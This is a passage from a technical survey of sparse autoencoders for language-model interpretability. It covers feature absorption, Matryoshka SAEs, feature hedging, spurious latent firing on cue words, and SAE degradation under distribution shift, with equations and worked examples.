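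They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent, and estimate the effect of removing each of the other latents. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly along the probe direction and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

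Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs that they trained on other models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents, and it varied widely between letters. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the method misses words where several latents share the S direction or a main latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the letter to the position where it answers.

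Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the removal experiment with a calculation that works at any layer and includes partial absorption. Let $u$ be the probe direction, scaled to length one. Latent $i$ contributes $z_i\, d_i \cdot u$ along it. If the probe classifies a word correctly and the main latents together contribute less than the activation's own value $x \cdot u$, the word's absorption score is

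$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i\, d_i \cdot u}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i\, d_i \cdot u + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot u}$$

where "other" stands for the remaining latents with a positive contribution. Suppose the activation's value is 10, the main latent contributes 3 and two other latents contribute 4 and 2. The score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the main latent were silent, the score would be 1. Words that don't meet the conditions score 0, and the result for an SAE is the mean over all words that the probe gets right.

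The mean score can be 0.2 even if the main latents fire on every word, because they may fire at reduced strength, so it is not the share of words they miss. The published settings also count every other latent, however slightly it overlaps with the probe direction, so some of the score comes from chance overlaps. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports both this fractional score and a stricter one, full absorption, which requires all main latents to be off and a single other latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's value along the probe direction.

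Both the original rate and the SAEBench score count each word in the model's vocabulary once, so "short" has the same weight as a rare word. Common words are more likely to have their own latents, so the share of running text with absorption may be higher than either figure.

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs with between 4,000 and 65,000 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, absorption got worse with width in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It was less severe when more latents could fire at once, and ReLU SAEs did worst. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption kept getting worse up to a million latents, even as reconstruction and the automatic interpretability score improved.

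### Matryoshka SAEs and later designs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found that gaps appeared in what a general latent fired on as dictionaries grew. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model for children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

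Their remedy is to make absorption costly in reconstruction error. The nested groups of a Matryoshka SAE are its first $m_1$ latents, its first $m_2$ latents and so on up to the whole dictionary, and the loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents.

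Suppose the parent's latent belongs to the smallest group and the child's latent only to a larger one. On the input $f_1 + f_2$, the smallest group's squared error is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it stays silent. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the penalty by only about its weight, $\lambda$, which was 0.00003 in the four-feature toy model. In an ordinary SAE, absorption doesn't increase the error, so even a tiny penalty encourages it.

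This protection works only if a group boundary separates the two latents. If no boundary ever does, the incentive to merge them remains. One version of the method therefore varies the group sizes at random during training, which moves the boundaries. In a toy model with a tree of features, an SAE trained this way had parent latents that kept firing when the child features were present, while those in an ordinary SAE went silent.

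On Gemma 2 2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, and reported a 30–40% advantage for this design on their clearest tests. Matryoshka SAEs were also the best at detecting concepts with a single latent. In the synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matryoshka SAE kept its lead in F1 when they changed the depth of the hierarchy, the correlations between features or the firing rates, though differences in absorption may not explain all of it.

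The main drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is weaker reconstruction. With fewer than 100 active latents, they ranked fifth of the seven designs at preserving the language model's predictions. Training takes somewhat longer because each group needs its own reconstruction. With more than 200 active latents, the design often had no advantage. The small groups are also narrow SAEs, which makes them prone to mixing correlated concepts in one latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next. Nested training also isn't a general fix for silent latents, since adding adjectives to a noun silenced about as many latents in Matryoshka SAEs as in others.

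Other designs learn the relations between latents explicitly. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges them in a hierarchy, and *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) allows more varied graphs. Each latent in a strict tree has only one parent, which is awkward for a word like "short" that both starts with S and is an adjective. *Tree SAE*, Chanin and colleagues, and SAEBench all measure absorption using first letters. Success on this test is weak evidence about concepts such as deception or bias, because it is much harder to list all their cases.

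### Error or efficient code?

Absorption need not lose any information. If "short" is present, "starts with S" follows, so a separate latent for the letter is redundant. The S direction is still in the reconstruction, and a reader can recover it by adding up what all the latents contribute along the general latent's decoder direction $d_1$:

$$d_1 \cdot (\hat{x} - b_{\text{dec}}) = \sum_i z_i\, d_i \cdot d_1$$

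In the first toy model, this sum is 1 whenever the parent is present, with or without the child, so it recovers every case that the parent's latent misses. Computing the sum requires no labelled data. On this view, it is a mistake to treat a single latent as a complete detector. Chanin and colleagues also suggest that absorption could help researchers discover hierarchies, because it leaves a recognizable mismatch between the encoder and decoder directions.

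Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, offer some support for treating such merging as efficient, although they define absorption differently. In their version, a general concept and its children, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapse into a single shared direction, so the specific latents are the ones that disappear. With $k$ children active at once, the shared latent saves $k - 1$ active latents but leaves out what distinguishes the children. If $\alpha$ is the size of that distinctive part for each child and every active latent costs $\lambda$, sharing is cheaper when

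$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

For three active children with $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.375. In synthetic tests, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. The formula doesn't apply to "short", where only one child is active, but it also shows that merging can be the best solution to the training problem, so better optimization would not remove it.

One argument for calling absorption an error is that it is efficient only under a penalty on active latents, which the researcher sets and the language model does not have. In the experiment on "short", the model used a direction that "short" shares with other S words. An SAE that splits this direction between two latents that look unrelated obscures what the words have in common. Someone who labels latent 6510 "starts with S" has no indication that it misses some S words, and switching it off to remove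 the concept leaves "short" unaffected.

Decoding is also harder in a real SAE than in the toy model because the directions overlap. Chanin and colleagues typically found a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 between an absorbing latent and the probe. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so if unrelated decoder directions were random, about 130 of 16,000 would exceed 0.05 by chance. The sum over all latents includes these accidental overlaps, which the encoder's cutoff is meant to filter out. Using the sum as a detector is also equivalent to running a linear classifier on the reconstruction, and a probe can classify the original activation without an SAE.

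A short list of absorbing latents would avoid most of the noise, but compiling it takes labelled examples or removal experiments, and the list has to cover the cases that are common in the new data. Even if absorption is an efficient code, users can rely on it only after doing much of the work that SAEs were supposed to save them. This matters much less for a classifier that takes all the latents as input than for a detector built on one latent.

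The code can also fail outright when a distribution shift breaks the link between the two concepts. The word "short" always starts with S, but warfarin is a rat poison as well as a medicine. On a pest-control site, the hypothetical warfarin latent would still add the medicine direction to the reconstruction, and the general latent could not cancel it because latent values are never negative. Someone interpreting the merged latent would then wrongly conclude that the text mentions a medicine.

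## Latents that fire without their concept

The warfarin latent misleads a reader on a pest-control site because warfarin and medicine always went together in its training text. Many spurious firings have a similar origin. An SAE can merge two correlated concepts in one latent, and a latent can track words that usually accompany its supposed concept. Unrelated concepts can also raise a latent's score because their directions overlap with its own. These faults may do little harm on the training text and become common when the inputs change. (Latents that fire on everything because of the average activation are a separate problem.)

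### Two concepts in one latent

In absorption, the general and the specific concept each have a latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when the SAE has room for only one of the two latents, training mixes part of the concept left out into the other concept's latent. They call this feature hedging.

Their simplest case is small enough to work out by hand. Let $f_1$ be the direction for recipes and $f_2$ the direction for oven temperatures, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. In this invented training text, oven temperatures occur only in recipes: 30% of inputs contain a recipe without an oven temperature, 10% contain both, and 60% contain neither. The SAE has a single latent, no constants, and one direction that serves as both encoder and decoder:

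$$d = \cos\varphi\, f_1 + \sin\varphi\, f_2$$

The latent's score on $x$ is $d \cdot x$, and the squared error is $\lVert x \rVert^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the error is

$$E(\varphi) = 0.3 \sin^2\varphi + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\varphi)$$

A latent for recipes alone has $\varphi = 0$ and an average error of 0.1, because it leaves out every oven temperature. The error is smallest when $\tan 2\varphi = 2/3$, or $\varphi \approx 16.8°$. This gives $d = 0.957 f_1 + 0.290 f_2$ and an error of 0.070, so training favors the mixed latent.

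| Input | Score of a pure recipe latent | Score of the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe alone | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Recipe with oven temperature | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Oven temperature alone | 0 | 0.29 |
| Oven temperature alone, four times as strong | 0 | 1.16 |

On the training text, the mixed latent detects recipes perfectly, because the inputs in the last two rows never occur there. They do occur on the website of a workshop that bakes paint onto car panels. Under ReLU, a score of 0.29 is enough for the latent to fire. A threshold of 0.5 would prevent this, unless the model represents oven temperatures four times as strongly, which raises the score above that of a plain recipe.

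The mixing gets worse when the concepts occur together more often. If 10% of inputs contain a recipe alone and 30% contain both, the best direction is $0.763 f_1 + 0.646 f_2$, and the latent scores almost as high on an oven temperature alone as on a recipe alone. Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss for both mixes of inputs and found that a sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing. In these inputs, an oven temperature never occurs without a recipe, so including it in the direction doesn't make the latent fire more often.

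They also trained one-latent SAEs on pairs of concepts with other relations:

- When the concepts were independent, the latent learned the first one correctly. The decoder's constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ took up the average amount of the second.
- When the second concept occurred in 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of those without it, a weak penalty allowed mixing and a strong one prevented it. Here a mixed latent would fire more often, so the penalty counts against it.
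- When the second concept was rarer alongside the first than without it, the latent acquired a negative component of the second. A stronger penalty did not help.

A negative component lowers the score when both concepts are present rather than causing spurious firing on the second concept, so hedging can also silence a latent. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated pairs correctly, which suggests that correlation is harmful only when the SAE has too few latents.

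### An active budget that is too small

An SAE with enough latents can still merge concepts if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five artificial concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE initialized at the correct solution moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four concepts each took on a component of the first.

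When the limit on active latents excludes a concept that is present, the SAE can recover part of it through a latent for another concept that often occurs with it. In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average, a trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions at the same L0. Every latent in the trained SAE was a mixture of concepts. At an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were correct.

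In the synthetic benchmark, lowering L0 raised precision, probably because a stricter cutoff removes weak spurious firings. But if L0 is too low, the latents' directions are wrong, and even the strongest firings can be spurious. A middle value should therefore work best, although it may differ between latents. JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 in the artificial data over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

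### How much merging happens in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for indirect signs of hedging in language models. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both for another 250 million. If the old latents contained parts of concepts that the new ones took over, those parts should disappear from the old latents' decoder directions. They measured how much these directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

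Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging score was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than in wider SAEs, but did not reach zero at any width. Narrowing an SAE to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off in their small inner groups. Adjusting how much each group's error counts in the loss improved the balance, but neither absorption nor hedging disappeared.

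The score doesn't measure how often hedging makes a latent fire wrongly, since a small foreign component may never push the latent over its cutoff. Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because old and new latents both tend to lie where the model's activations vary most. A change in one is therefore likely to overlap somewhat with the other even without hedging. The steep fall with width is harder to explain by such overlap, and it agrees with the toy model.

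In *Sparse but Wrong*, classifiers built on SAEs with 32,768 latents performed best when L0, the average number of latents active per token, was around 200. The benchmark covered more than 100 classification tasks, and the SAEs were trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. L0 values below 100 were very common in a quick search of Neuronpedia, a public library of SAEs. Many latents people inspect may therefore be mixtures of concepts, though a peak in classification accuracy is only indirect evidence for that.

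### Words that accompany a concept

A latent with a clean direction can still have the wrong label. For example, a latent that fires on worked solutions to mathematics problems and rarely on web pages might represent reasoning or the word "wait", which models often write when they reconsider a step. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested which explanation fits latents that a common method selects as "reasoning features".

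Ma and colleagues compared reasoning text with ordinary text. They took 1,000 texts from each source, in stretches of 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest value on each text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two sources' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

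To test for spurious firing, they found the words and short phrases on which each latent fired most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They placed three words at the start, spread them through the text or substituted them for existing words. Other versions used phrases of two or three tokens, or words together with their usual preceding context. Each latent was then graded by the largest effect that any of these insertions had. For the 14 main combinations, which use two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the results were:

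| Effect of the inserted words | Range across combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Large ($d$ of at least 0.8) | 23–66% of latents | 44% |
| Medium (0.5–0.8) | 6–16% | 12% |
| Small (0.2–0.5) | 14–25% | 18% |
| Negligible | 10–55% | 26% |

The paper's figure of 45–90% of latents responding to inserted words includes small effects, and taking the largest of several effects inflates it somewhat. But the large effects are hard to dismiss, because a few inserted words could raise these latents about as much as a whole passage of reasoning. The average effect of insertion ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 across combinations, compared with 0.68 to 1.04 for the average difference between reasoning and ordinary text, which was used to select the latents.

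Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the latents with negligible effects. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each latent's strongest words and examples and asked it to guess what the latent detects. Gemini wrote texts that fit the guess but contained no reasoning. It also took the reasoning passages on which the latent fired most strongly and reworded them without changing their content. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if the latent fired at more than half of its highest value on the reasoning examples, and a reworded passage counted against it if the latent fired at less than 5% of that value. The search ended once it had found three such texts of each kind, or after ten rounds.

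None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. Some fired on openers such as "Let's break down", and others fired on the formal phrasing of a textbook problem.

The zero result is weaker evidence against these latents than it seems, because the search was designed to find failures. Three spurious firings and three misses show that a latent is imperfect, but not how often it fails on ordinary text, and many useful latents might also fail within ten rounds. Gemini both wrote the tests and gave the final verdict. The selection method also favours latents that respond to cue words, since worked solutions and web pages differ in vocabulary at least as much as in reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to latents selected this way and acknowledge that several latents together might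 represent reasoning.

### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect such latents. In their model, the activation on a reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue word and $g$ is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The vector $g$ is random and spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE already has a decoder direction for each of the $k$ directions and minimizes squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent values. The best code then shrinks every value by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero.

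The cue survives because its strength lies in one direction. The rest is divided among many directions, and each share may be too small. The expected squared length that remains is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\, \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 0.9 of its value. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, at most 48% of its squared length survives. With 1,000 directions, less than 0.2% survives.

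Ma and colleagues' model explains how an SAE could lose a concept that has many forms, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. In the model, the cue is the only thing that all reasoning texts share. If a language model had one shared direction for reasoning, a latent could represent it as easily as the cue. Ma and colleagues present their model only as motivation for their experiments.

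Latents can fire without their concept even when the concept is as clear-cut as a word's first letter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the first letters of almost 169,000 vocabulary tokens. Among the latents that fired on at least 70% of a letter's tokens, they chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. It matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases.

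Most of these latents were too broad. The one for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the latents generally tended to fire on tokens with the letter in second place. They seem to track something like "this letter is near the start". Requiring latents to cover 70% of a letter's tokens favours broad ones, so the test probably overstates spurious firing among letter latents in general. A small test can also miss the error. A written rule for the B latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

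### Separating the cue from the concept

Inserting words into random text tests only whether the words are enough to make a latent fire. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested passages that express a concept without its usual words. They did this for five relations: causal explanation, planning, backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle), conditional assumption and generalizing from examples. For example, a passage about a driver who turns round at a closed road shows backtracking even without the word "wait", while a sign asking visitors to wait does not.

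To test whether SAEs do better when they encode longer stretches of text, the researchers trained five SAEs with 65,536 latents each on activations from Qwen3.5-9B. The BatchTopK SAE and the Temporal SAE encode single tokens, and the Temporal SAE is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar latent values. The other three encode the average activation of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk, and Joint-Chunk does both.

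The test had four steps:

1. A language model wrote 500 passages for each relation. The researchers used 400 to choose one latent per relation for each SAE and kept the other 100 for testing.
2. They set each latent's cutoff so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents.
3. The language model wrote a cue-free version of each test passage, with the relation intact but its usual words removed.
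4. It also wrote a cue-only version on the same topic, with the words kept but the relation removed.

On the cue-free backtracking passages, the Mean-Chunk latent had a recall of 66%, while both token-level latents were below 5%. The Temporal SAE had the highest recall of the five SAEs on the original passages, so a test on those alone would have favoured it, even though it misses almost all backtracking when the wording changes.

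Across all five relations, Wang and colleagues average the latents' recall on cue-free passages with the share of cue-only passages on which they correctly stay silent. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%. A latent that always fired or never fired would score 50%, so both SAEs did worse than a detector that ignores the text. Temporal's score implies that its latents fired spuriously on at least 48% of the cue-only passages, even if their cue-free recall was zero. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59% and 64%, which is better but still far from reliable.

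However, the comparison is not neutral, because the researchers wrote the control passages using the words that had activated the two token-level SAEs. The cue-free versions omit those words and the cue-only versions keep them. If the Mean-Chunk latents depend on other cues, such as a typical sequence of events or a narrative tone, the test may not detect this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is built around the token-level SAEs' cues, and defend it as a model of searches for reasoning that lacks the usual words.

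The token-level SAEs also had more chances to fire, because activation on any one token in the document counted. When the researchers averaged the BatchTopK latents over 128-token chunks and reset the cutoffs, the backtracking latent correctly rejected 24 percentage points more of the cue-only passages, but its recall on the original passages fell by 31 points. Some of its spurious firing therefore came from the scoring method, but averaging did not make it a good detector of backtracking.

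Encoding whole chunks seems promising for finding latents for concepts that span several sentences. It can't show which word carries the concept, and the result comes from one model and artificial passages. The paired design is useful for any SAE if each latent's control passages include the words that activate it most strongly. Such tests also matter for security, because people can deliberately write text that makes a latent fire without its concept.

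### Overlap between directions

Even a latent with the right direction and the right label can fire spuriously, because a language model has more concepts than dimensions. Suppose the activation is a sum of concept directions $f_j$ with strengths $c_j$. The score of a latent for concept $i$ is then

$$a_i = c_i\, (w_i \cdot f_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} c_j\, (w_i \cdot f_j) + \text{constant}$$

The sum in the middle is interference from the other concepts. Each term is usually small, but together they can exceed the cutoff when concept $i$ is absent.

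A rough calculation shows how this depends on the input. Suppose every active concept has a strength of 1, the directions are random, and the encoder direction equals the concept's own direction. In $n$ dimensions, each overlap has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the interference from $K$ active concepts has one of $\sqrt{K/n}$. With the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B and a cutoff of 0.5, the chance of a spurious firing is:

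| Active concepts | Typical interference | Chance per latent | Spurious firings among 16,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.03% | about 6 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.8% | about 130 |

Doubling the number of active concepts makes spurious firing more than 20 times as common. In an SAE with a fixed threshold, text that has more active concepts than the training text, or that the model represents more strongly, could therefore activate many latents at once. A TopK SAE would still select only $k$ latents, but some could be wrong.

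Real encoders should do better on text like their training text, because training can turn an encoder direction away from concepts that often interfere. This correction depends on which concepts were common in the training text, so it may not help with new ones.

Most firings from overlap should be weak, since they come from sums of small terms. This fits EleutherAI's finding that weak firings match a latent's apparent concept less well. *Sparse but Wrong* measures the overlap itself by computing $d_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$, how far the activation $x$ points along a latent's decoder direction, for every latent on many inputs. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, so most of these values should be close to zero.

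In SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the values clustered tightly around zero at an L0 of 200 but spread widely at L0s of 10 and 2,000. At an L0 of 750, most values were closer to zero than at 200, but a second group of values appeared above 10. The researchers suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. The spread doesn't distinguish unavoidable overlap from the merging of correlated concepts. It also doesn't measure how many firings are spurious, because the encoder and the cutoff determine when a latent fires. Counting spurious firings directly would require sampling a latent's firings at every strength and checking how often the concept is present at each level, first on familiar text and then on new text.

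### Staying silent on unfamiliar inputs

Zhang and colleagues show why a latent's failure to fire on unfamiliar inputs is only weak evidence that it is reliable. They trained SAEs on representations of Imagenette, which has ten classes of images, and of sentences from Yelp reviews with one to five stars. They then looked for combinations of latents that all fire on a given class and not on anything else. The inputs included artificial vectors outside the range of the real data, which the combination was supposed to reject.

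When the artificial vectors made up 20% of the inputs, only 2.2% of them fell inside the selected regions on Imagenette and 0.6% on Yelp. But when the researchers gave rejection more weight in choosing the latents, errors on the real data increased. On Imagenette, the average error rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs. On Yelp, where the error was already high, it rose only from 0.170 to 0.178.

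The Yelp latents' error is barely lower than that of a detector that never fires. Such a detector rejects every unfamiliar input and is wrong only on members of the class it should find, so its error, averaged over classes, would be 0.10 on Imagenette and 0.20 on Yelp. A low rate of firing on unfamiliar inputs is therefore weak evidence of a good detector unless recall is also good. The artificial vectors were probably easy to reject too, since they pointed in random directions and did not resemble near misses such as the chess pie.

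In a further experiment with a real class, Zhang and colleagues removed all images of tench, a freshwater fish, from the SAE's training data and then looked for latents that could detect it. In the ReLU SAE, the best combination of latents had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so few of its detections were wrong, but it missed 39% of the tench images.

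## New data that the dictionary does not cover, and ways to adapt it

The SAE trained without images of tench could still detect most of them using a combination of its existing latents. New data can also contain concepts that no existing latent or combination of latents represents.

When the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the result depends on the sparsity rule. Suppose the concept has a strength of 5 and the closest latent has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with its direction, so the latent's score is 2. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 3, no latent fires and the concept is missing from the reconstruction. Under TopK, the latent may fire because no other latent scores higher. It would remove only 16% of the squared error, and because it stands for something else, someone reading the latents would see the wrong concept.

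### Longer texts and other languages

One of the first tests of this problem, in 2024, used public SAEs for GPT-2 small trained on 128-token sequences of web text. On 1,024-token sequences from the same source, their reconstruction error, L0 and ΔCE looked normal for roughly the first 128 tokens and then rose steeply, most of all in the early layers. The number of concepts per token presumably doesn't jump at token 129, so many of the extra firings were probably spurious.

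At the first layer, the cause of the error is fairly clear. GPT-2's activations there are the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and the SAE was never trained on the vectors for later positions. In deeper layers, the position vector is a much smaller part of the activation, so it probably explains less of the error.

The same test replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions while the model answered questions. On short passages with a missing last word, the early-layer SAEs did little harm. On a children's book test with 20 sentences of context, they reduced accuracy from 42% to almost zero, while the later-layer SAEs preserved about two thirds of it. The texts differ in more than length, but the pattern matches the first result.

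A change of subject or language can also degrade an SAE's performance. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-7B as it processed educational web pages, then applied the SAE to other text. They measured explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

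| Text | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 0.72 | 50 |
| United Nations debates | 0.69 | 56 |
| Chemistry | 0.57 | 47 |
| German | 0.56 | 52 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 57 |
| Japanese | 0.35 | 58 |

Slightly more latents fire on Japanese than on the web pages, but they capture half as much. This loss isn't inevitable. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on Russian (0.66) as on the web pages (0.67), and its score fell only on chemistry, to 0.55.

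### Compressed models

The model can also change while the text stays the same. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Their pruning method, WANDA, removes weights that are small or that multiply weak inputs. They then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models.

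The original SAEs performed nearly as well as the new ones on reconstruction and on the SAEBench absorption test. For the attention output of a middle layer of Gemma, the original SAE did slightly better (0.852 compared with 0.824) on one measure of how well the model's predictions are preserved when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations. Gupte and colleagues could also prune a quarter of the SAE's own weights with little further loss.

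This is encouraging for reusing SAEs, but WANDA is designed to change a model's activations as little as possible, so the shift is mild. The tests also don't compare which latents fire on a given text before and after pruning, so individual latents could have gone silent without affecting these results much.

### The faithfulness gap

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for such losses. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE learns mostly from the directions with high variance. On new data, the activations may vary strongly along other directions.

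Their starting point is the second-moment matrix:

$$M = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

For any unit vector $u$, $u^\top M u$ is the average squared size of the activations along $u$, often called their energy. The energy along each eigenvector of $M$ is its eigenvalue, with the eigenvalues ordered $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$. The top $r$ eigenvectors are the $r$ perpendicular directions with the most energy, and they span the active subspace. Because $M$ is computed without subtracting the average activation, a change in that average can also move the active subspace.

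The dictionary has a subspace of its own, made up of the $r$ directions along which its decoder directions point most heavily (the top singular vectors of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Let $P_{\text{train}}$, $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{dec}}$ be the projections onto the active subspace of the training data, that of the new data and the dictionary's subspace. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the last two:

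$$G = \lVert P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

The subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is zero when the subspaces coincide and $\sqrt{2r}$ when they are perpendicular.

Lim and colleagues prove two propositions. The first limits how far the active subspace can turn when the data change:

$$\lVert P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{train}} \rVert_F \le \frac{2}{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}} \lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{train}} \rVert_F$$

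The eigenvalues are those of $M_{\text{train}}$. A small change in $M$ can turn the subspace only slightly if energy drops clearly between the last direction inside it and the first one outside. If the dictionary's subspace matches $P_{\text{train}}$, the same limit applies to the gap.

The second proposition relates the gap to the projection loss, $L(P) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - Px \rVert_2^2$, which is the energy lost by keeping only the part of each new activation that lies in a subspace:

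$$\frac{\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}}{2}\, G^2 \;\le\; L(P_{\text{dec}}) - L(P_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_n}{2}\, G^2$$

The eigenvalues are now those of $M_{\text{new}}$. Every subspace of this size loses at least $P_{\text{new}}$, so the middle term is the avoidable loss. For each of the strongest new directions, the proof takes the share that the dictionary's subspace misses, and these shares sum to $G^2/2$. Each unit missed adds at least $\lambda_r - \lambda_{r+1}$ to the loss, because the subspace covers a weaker direction instead.

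To illustrate both results in two dimensions, suppose the training activations have energy 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, and the dictionary's subspace is the horizontal axis ($r = 1$). The new activations have the same shape but are rotated.

| Rotation | Faithfulness gap | Projection loss | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.71 | 3 | 2 |
| 60° | 1.22 | 7 | 6 |
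| 90° | 1.41 | 9 | 8 |

At 30°, $M$ has changed by 5.66, so the first proposition bounds the gap by 1.41, twice the actual gap of 0.71. In two dimensions, both sides of the second proposition are equal and give the avoidable loss exactly: $\frac{9-1}{2} \times 0.71^2 = 2$.

However, the gap doesn't show whether the dictionary has a latent for a given direction. Suppose the dictionary has three horizontal latents and one vertical one. Its strongest direction is horizontal, so at a rotation of 90° the gap is as large as possible, even though the vertical latent is the one needed to represent the new data. Real dictionaries have far more latents than the activations have dimensions, and their $r$ strongest directions describe only part of what they can represent.

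Lim and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters for SAEs. They tested web text from after the model's training cutoff, companies' financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts meant to provoke false answers. With $r = 64$, the largest possible gap is 11.31. For an SAE on GPT-2, the gap was already 9.76 on the training data. It hardly changed on the newer web text but rose to just under 11 on the filings and HaluEval. The SAE's subspace overlaps about 26% with the active subspace of its training data and 6% with that of the filings, while two random subspaces of this size would overlap about 8%.

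The theory fits transcoders better. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a model component's output from its input. The GPT-2 transcoder's gap rose from 5.89 to 9.79 on the filings.

### Realigning the decoder

Lim and colleagues' repair, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), changes the decoder but not the encoder. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors from the new data and works in two steps.

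The first step rotates the dictionary's subspace onto the new active subspace:

$$\widetilde{W} = U_{\text{new}}\, T\, U_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}$$

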